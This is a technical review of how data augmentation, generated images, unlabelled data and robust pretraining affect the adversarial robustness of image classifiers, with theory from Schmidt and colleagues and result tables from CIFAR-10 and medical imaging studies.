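Flips, shifts and CutMix all reuse the training photographs, which limits how much new information they can add. In the preprint *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues checked this by finding the nearest neighbour of altered images among the training and test photographs. Images made with Mixup, Cutout or CutMix were mostly closest to a training photograph. Additional real photographs had neighbours in both sets, so they covered more of what the network would be tested on.

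In the preprint, adding images generated by a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, compared with 60.07% for CutMix without them. Using CutMix as well added only 0.6 points, for 64.20%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a better image generator and up to 50 million images. Each batch was 20% to 30% real photographs and the rest generated images. Robust overfitting disappeared, and robust accuracy reached 70.69%. They did not use CutMix for these results, and found that stronger augmentations, including IDBH, added little once generated images were used.

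RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. In April 2026 the top model came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained with 300 million generated images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score that the leaderboard did not list. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, instead of relying on convolutional filters.

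The table shows how the records, in per cent, rose at 8/255. The first row is the highest RobustBench entry that used neither generated images nor extra real data. Rebuffi and colleagues reached a higher figure, 60.07%, with CutMix, but the leaderboard did not list it.

| Network and year | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20, 2024 | None | 86.10 | 58.09 |
| WRN-70-16, 2021 | 1 million, with CutMix | 88.54 | 64.20 |
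| WRN-70-16, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Vision transformer, 2025 | 50 million | 95.76 | 74.97 |

RobustBench records the use of generated images but not routine flips and shifts, so it cannot show how much geometric augmentation contributes to the leading results. The networks also differ in size and training time; for example, Wu and colleagues trained their record model for 10,000 passes. But they tested generated images on a smaller transformer while keeping everything else the same. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 56.85% with real photographs only, 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one, and 73.56% with generated images only.

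On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still listed Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 network first, with 42.67% under AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

More generated images may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% as networks and datasets grow. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with handwritten digits.

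These records also depend on having plenty of real data to train the image generator. CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 labelled photographs, and Wang, Pang and colleagues used the labels to specify which class of image to generate. In their Tiny ImageNet experiments, images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while images from one trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. A generator trained on a few hundred labelled images would probably help much less.

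## Can augmentation supply the extra data that robust training needs?

A network usually needs more training images to resist pixel attacks than to classify clean images. Rotated and mirrored copies can supply some of this extra data if the classes are symmetric under rotation and reflection. In an idealised case, an image and its seven copies are almost as useful as eight separate images. There is no comparable evidence for photographs. In experiments so far, unlabelled images have raised robust accuracy much more than stronger augmentation has.

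### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a simple problem with two classes. Each image is a list of d pixel values. The average image is θ for one class and −θ for the other, where the entries of θ are about 1 in size, and every pixel has random noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has n training images, each labelled +1 or −1. It estimates θ by multiplying each image by its label and averaging the results, like the projection estimators of Tahmasebi and colleagues. To classify a new image, it multiplies each pixel by the matching entry of this estimate, ŵ, and predicts the sign of the sum.

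If σ is below a certain multiple of d^(1/4), one training image is very likely to give 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to ε in every pixel, the same method needs a constant times ε²√d images. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, at the highest noise level in this range, any method trained on fewer than about ε²√d/log d images has an expected robust accuracy barely above the 50% that guessing would give.

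A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, and the square root of that is about 55. The formula also contains ε² and an unknown constant, so 55 images may not be enough. Under the formula, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the size of the image, while one example can still be enough for clean accuracy.

For example, suppose every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. After one training image, the typical error in each weight is four times as large as the true weight. On a clean test image, these errors mostly cancel across the 3,072 pixels, so accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by pushing every pixel against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.5, accuracy falls to about 2%. Ten training images reduce the errors in the weights enough to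 bring robust accuracy above 99%.

The need for extra data also depends on the kind of image. In a second model, every pixel is either +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training image is again enough for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding step to networks for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. The step greatly reduced the number of images needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A correct assumption about the data can therefore replace some examples, and symmetry is another such assumption.

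### When copies count as new images

Suppose that the average image of each class looks the same after any flip or quarter turn. Most pixels belong to an orbit of eight, and all eight then have the same true average. Let s be the noise variance of a pixel in a single image. Averaging the estimate ŵ over the eight transformations in D4 reduces the noise variance at such a pixel from

$$\frac{s}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{s}{8n}.$$

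For that pixel, this is equivalent to having eight times the data. Pixels on a diagonal have orbits of four, so they gain a factor of four. The calculation applies Chen and colleagues' idea of augmentation as group averaging to Schmidt and colleagues' model.

In the numerical example, averaging one training image over its eight versions raises robust accuracy from about 2% to 98%. Eight separate images would give 99%. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Averaging would not remove a lighting change that brightens the whole picture, because the eight pixels averaged at each position would all brighten equally.

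The method fails when the classes are not symmetric. If θ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, averaging mixes unrelated pixels and keeps only about 13% of the squared signal. Clean accuracy from one training image drops from above 99.9% to about 88%. Schmidt and colleagues use a random θ in their proof that no method can do much better, so the eightfold gain does not contradict their result.

Photographs fall somewhere in between. For cars, which are roughly symmetric only from left to right, the gain would be at most twofold.

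Even with perfect symmetry, D4 augmentation multiplies the data by at most eight, while the number of images needed grows as √d, where d is the input dimension. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 makes √d eight times larger, which cancels the whole gain.

Symmetry might also help generate extra images from a small collection. *Statistical Guarantees of Group-Invariant GANs* (2023) studies generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, with symmetry built in. For a symmetric distribution, the number of training images they need falls in proportion to the size of the symmetry group. Augmenting the training images of an ordinary generator does not achieve the same overall reduction in error.

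### How many copies guarantee a margin?

*Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) examines how many points must be added to keep the boundary between classes away from the original training images. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest of these images. The paper assumes the worst case, in which training may return the classifier with the smallest margin among all those that label every original and added point correctly.

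A linear classifier in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 added points to guarantee that its boundary doesn't touch a training point. In a plane, for example, with only two added points, there is always a straight line that separates the classes but touches a training point. Images with 3,072 values need at least 3,073 added points. D4 gives each image at most seven new versions, so producing that many points takes at least 439 training images. Even then, the guarantee might fail because the copies may be in the wrong places. Rajput and colleagues also studied more flexible classifiers, which only have to give the same label to everything between nearby images of the same class. For these classifiers, some datasets require about d + 1 copies of every image.

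Random noise is an inefficient way to produce the points. If all N added points lie at a distance r from their originals, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{guaranteed margin} \le r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With d = 3,072 values and δ = 0.05, a million noisy copies guarantee a margin of at most about a tenth of r. A margin of half of r would take more than 10¹⁶⁵ copies. Much larger noise can guarantee the same margin with fewer copies, provided it does not mix the classes together. With a well-chosen r, about d² copies of each image guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible margin, but that is still more than nine million.

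These results are probably too pessimistic for real networks, since training does not select for the worst classifier. Rajput and colleagues also note that flips and rotations often move an image too far for their analysis of small changes. Still, the results quantify the earlier objection that a few isolated copies cannot cover every direction an attacker could use.

### Adversarial training on small datasets

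Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. For house numbers, where they had more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. They did not test whether augmentation changes this.

Medical collections are often much smaller. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with augmentation on three of them. Their method, RTDA, trains on attacked images and adds a consistency penalty across the original, augmented and attacked versions of each image. The augmentation consisted of contrast changes and AugMix, so the study does not isolate the effect of flips or rotations. They used 80% of each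 collection for training and attacked the rest with 20 steps of PGD:

| Images | Number | Clean accuracy with RTDA | Robust accuracy, compared with plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 6,432 | No loss | 3 to 5 points lower under strong attacks |
| Mammograms | 9,173 | No loss | Higher, up to a budget of 8 |
| Lung ultrasound | 3,119 | Slightly lower | Lower, but still above 70% under the strongest attack |

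RTDA therefore improved on plain adversarial training in only one of the three cases. Its benefit was clearer on X-rays with altered contrast, where its predicted probabilities stayed more reliable.

The mammogram result is hard to interpret. Even the ordinary network stayed above 50% accuracy up to a budget of 5, and the researchers suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, however, more pixels make robustness harder to learn. The budget's units may partly explain the mammogram result. If the budget is an L2 norm and brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 8 spread evenly over a greyscale image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels changes each pixel by only about 2/255.

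The ultrasound collection is also smaller than it looks, because its 3,119 frames come from 195 videos. If frames from the same video ended up in both the training and test sets, the reported accuracies are too high.

The variety of augmentations may matter more than any single operation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, robust accuracy rose steadily as adversarial training used more types of augmentation. This result agrees with Li and Spratling's results on ordinary photographs but does not show how much of the benefit comes from geometric changes.

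When only a handful of images are available, recent work relies on a pretrained model. Khan and Krawczyk gave their factory-defect detector four normal examples of each product and left the pretrained model's weights unchanged. A PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 made the detector score normal items as more defective than damaged ones.

Their defence randomly shifts the test image by a few pixels several times and takes the median score. A small extra network, trained on the four examples with noise and simulated attacks, also corrects the image's features. Together, these steps raised AUROC under attack by about 27% and lowered performance on clean images by at most about 3%. Geometric changes therefore helped at test time, but the pretrained model supplied most of the knowledge that the four examples lacked.

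### Unlabelled images as an alternative

Training a network to give consistent answers does not require correct labels, so unlabelled images can help. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), as did Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In the basic method, an ordinary network learns from the labelled images and guesses labels for the unlabelled ones. A second network then goes through adversarial training on both sets.

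Uesato and colleagues prove that the extra images needed for robustness in the two-class model of Schmidt and colleagues can all be unlabelled. One labelled image is enough if the learner also has a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 come close to this. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step attack:

| Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
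| 4,000 labelled | 32.5% |
| 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled from the web | 48.6% |
| 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled from CIFAR-10 | 54.1% |
| 36,000 labelled | 55.5% |

Using all of D4 on the 4,000 labelled photographs would add nearly as many images, 28,000, but no new cars or breeds of dog.

Unlabelled images can improve robustness even when many of their guessed labels are wrong. In another experiment, the network that guessed the labels had learned from only 500 images and was wrong 48% of the time. Adding the unlabelled images still raised robust accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, although the final training also used 4,000 correctly labelled images.

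These gains might be smaller under a stronger attack. When Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 web images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, robust accuracy was 5.1 points higher than with TRADES on the labelled images alone. Under a stronger attack, the difference was only 0.8 points with a network of the same size.

Carmon and colleagues compared unlabelled images directly with stronger augmentation, using a WRN-28-10 network and all 50,000 labels. These are accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

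| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 84.8 | 47.5 |
| With Cutout | 85.8 | 51.2 |
| With AutoAugment | 84.5 | 47.4 |
| With 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7 | 62.5 |

AutoAugment, which includes rotations, did not help. But the table exaggerates the benefit of unlabelled photographs, because robust overfitting lowered the accuracy in the first row. With early stopping and different training settings, the same network reached 54.1% without extra images, so the photographs add about 8 points.

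Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, report that adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.2% to 58.6%. They reached 57.8% with 100,000 photographs by favouring those near the boundary between classes. Choosing 100,000 at random gave 54.2%.

But unlabelled images have to be relevant. When Carmon and colleagues used random web pictures that rarely showed any of the ten classes, the extra images barely helped adversarial training. For a rare disease or a new product, there may be few suitable images, while rotated copies are always available.

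### Robust pretraining as an alternative

The missing data can also come from a different task. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially trained a network on ImageNet before training it on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues reported 57.4% robust accuracy for this network, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without pretraining and 62.5% for their own method, which used unlabelled photographs. A more thorough attack, with 1,000 random starting points, reduced the pretrained network's score to 52.9%. The other two networks were not tested with that attack, and the three also differed in their training methods, so this ranking is only a rough guide.

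The pretrained network also used all the CIFAR-10 labels, so the result does not show how well robust pretraining works with only a few hundred labels. Robust pretraining could suit a small laboratory, which could download a robust pretrained model without collecting any images. But ordinary pretraining is not enough by itself, as the attacks on Khan and Krawczyk's detector show.

### Labels and augmentation have not varied together

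No published study appears to vary both the number of labels and the use of rotations or flips, and then measure robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues varied only the number of labels. With 500,000 unlabelled photographs, 8,000 labels were enough to beat adversarial training that used all 50,000 labels but no extra images, and 2,000 labels came within 2 percentage points of it. Every network in that comparison was trained with crops and flips. The results are slightly optimistic, because the model that selected the unlabelled photographs was trained on all 50,000 labels.

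*ActiveAugment* (2026) comes close to the missing experiment. It draws 1,000 images from each of several datasets, some of them medical, and trains networks on between 10 and 800 of them, with different augmentation methods or none. But it measures robustness on augmented test images, without any pixel attack. These are the nearest studies:

| Study | Labelled training images | Augmentation | Robustness test |
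|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Subsets of increasing size | Not compared | PGD |
| Yao and colleagues | 300 to the full set | Standard training or joint attacks on crops | PGD |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2,000 to 50,000 | Crops and flips throughout | PGD |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues | One size per dataset | Contrast changes and AugMix | PGD |
| *ActiveAugment* | 10 to 800 | Several methods or none | Augmented images |

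Adversarial training on 800 images takes little compute, so a researcher could repeat the *ActiveAugment* design with adversarially trained networks. The experiment could compare no augmentation, flips and all of D4, and test every network with AutoAttack. It would need more than the 100 test images per dataset that *ActiveAugment* used. At a robust accuracy of 30%, 100 images give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of flip augmentation.
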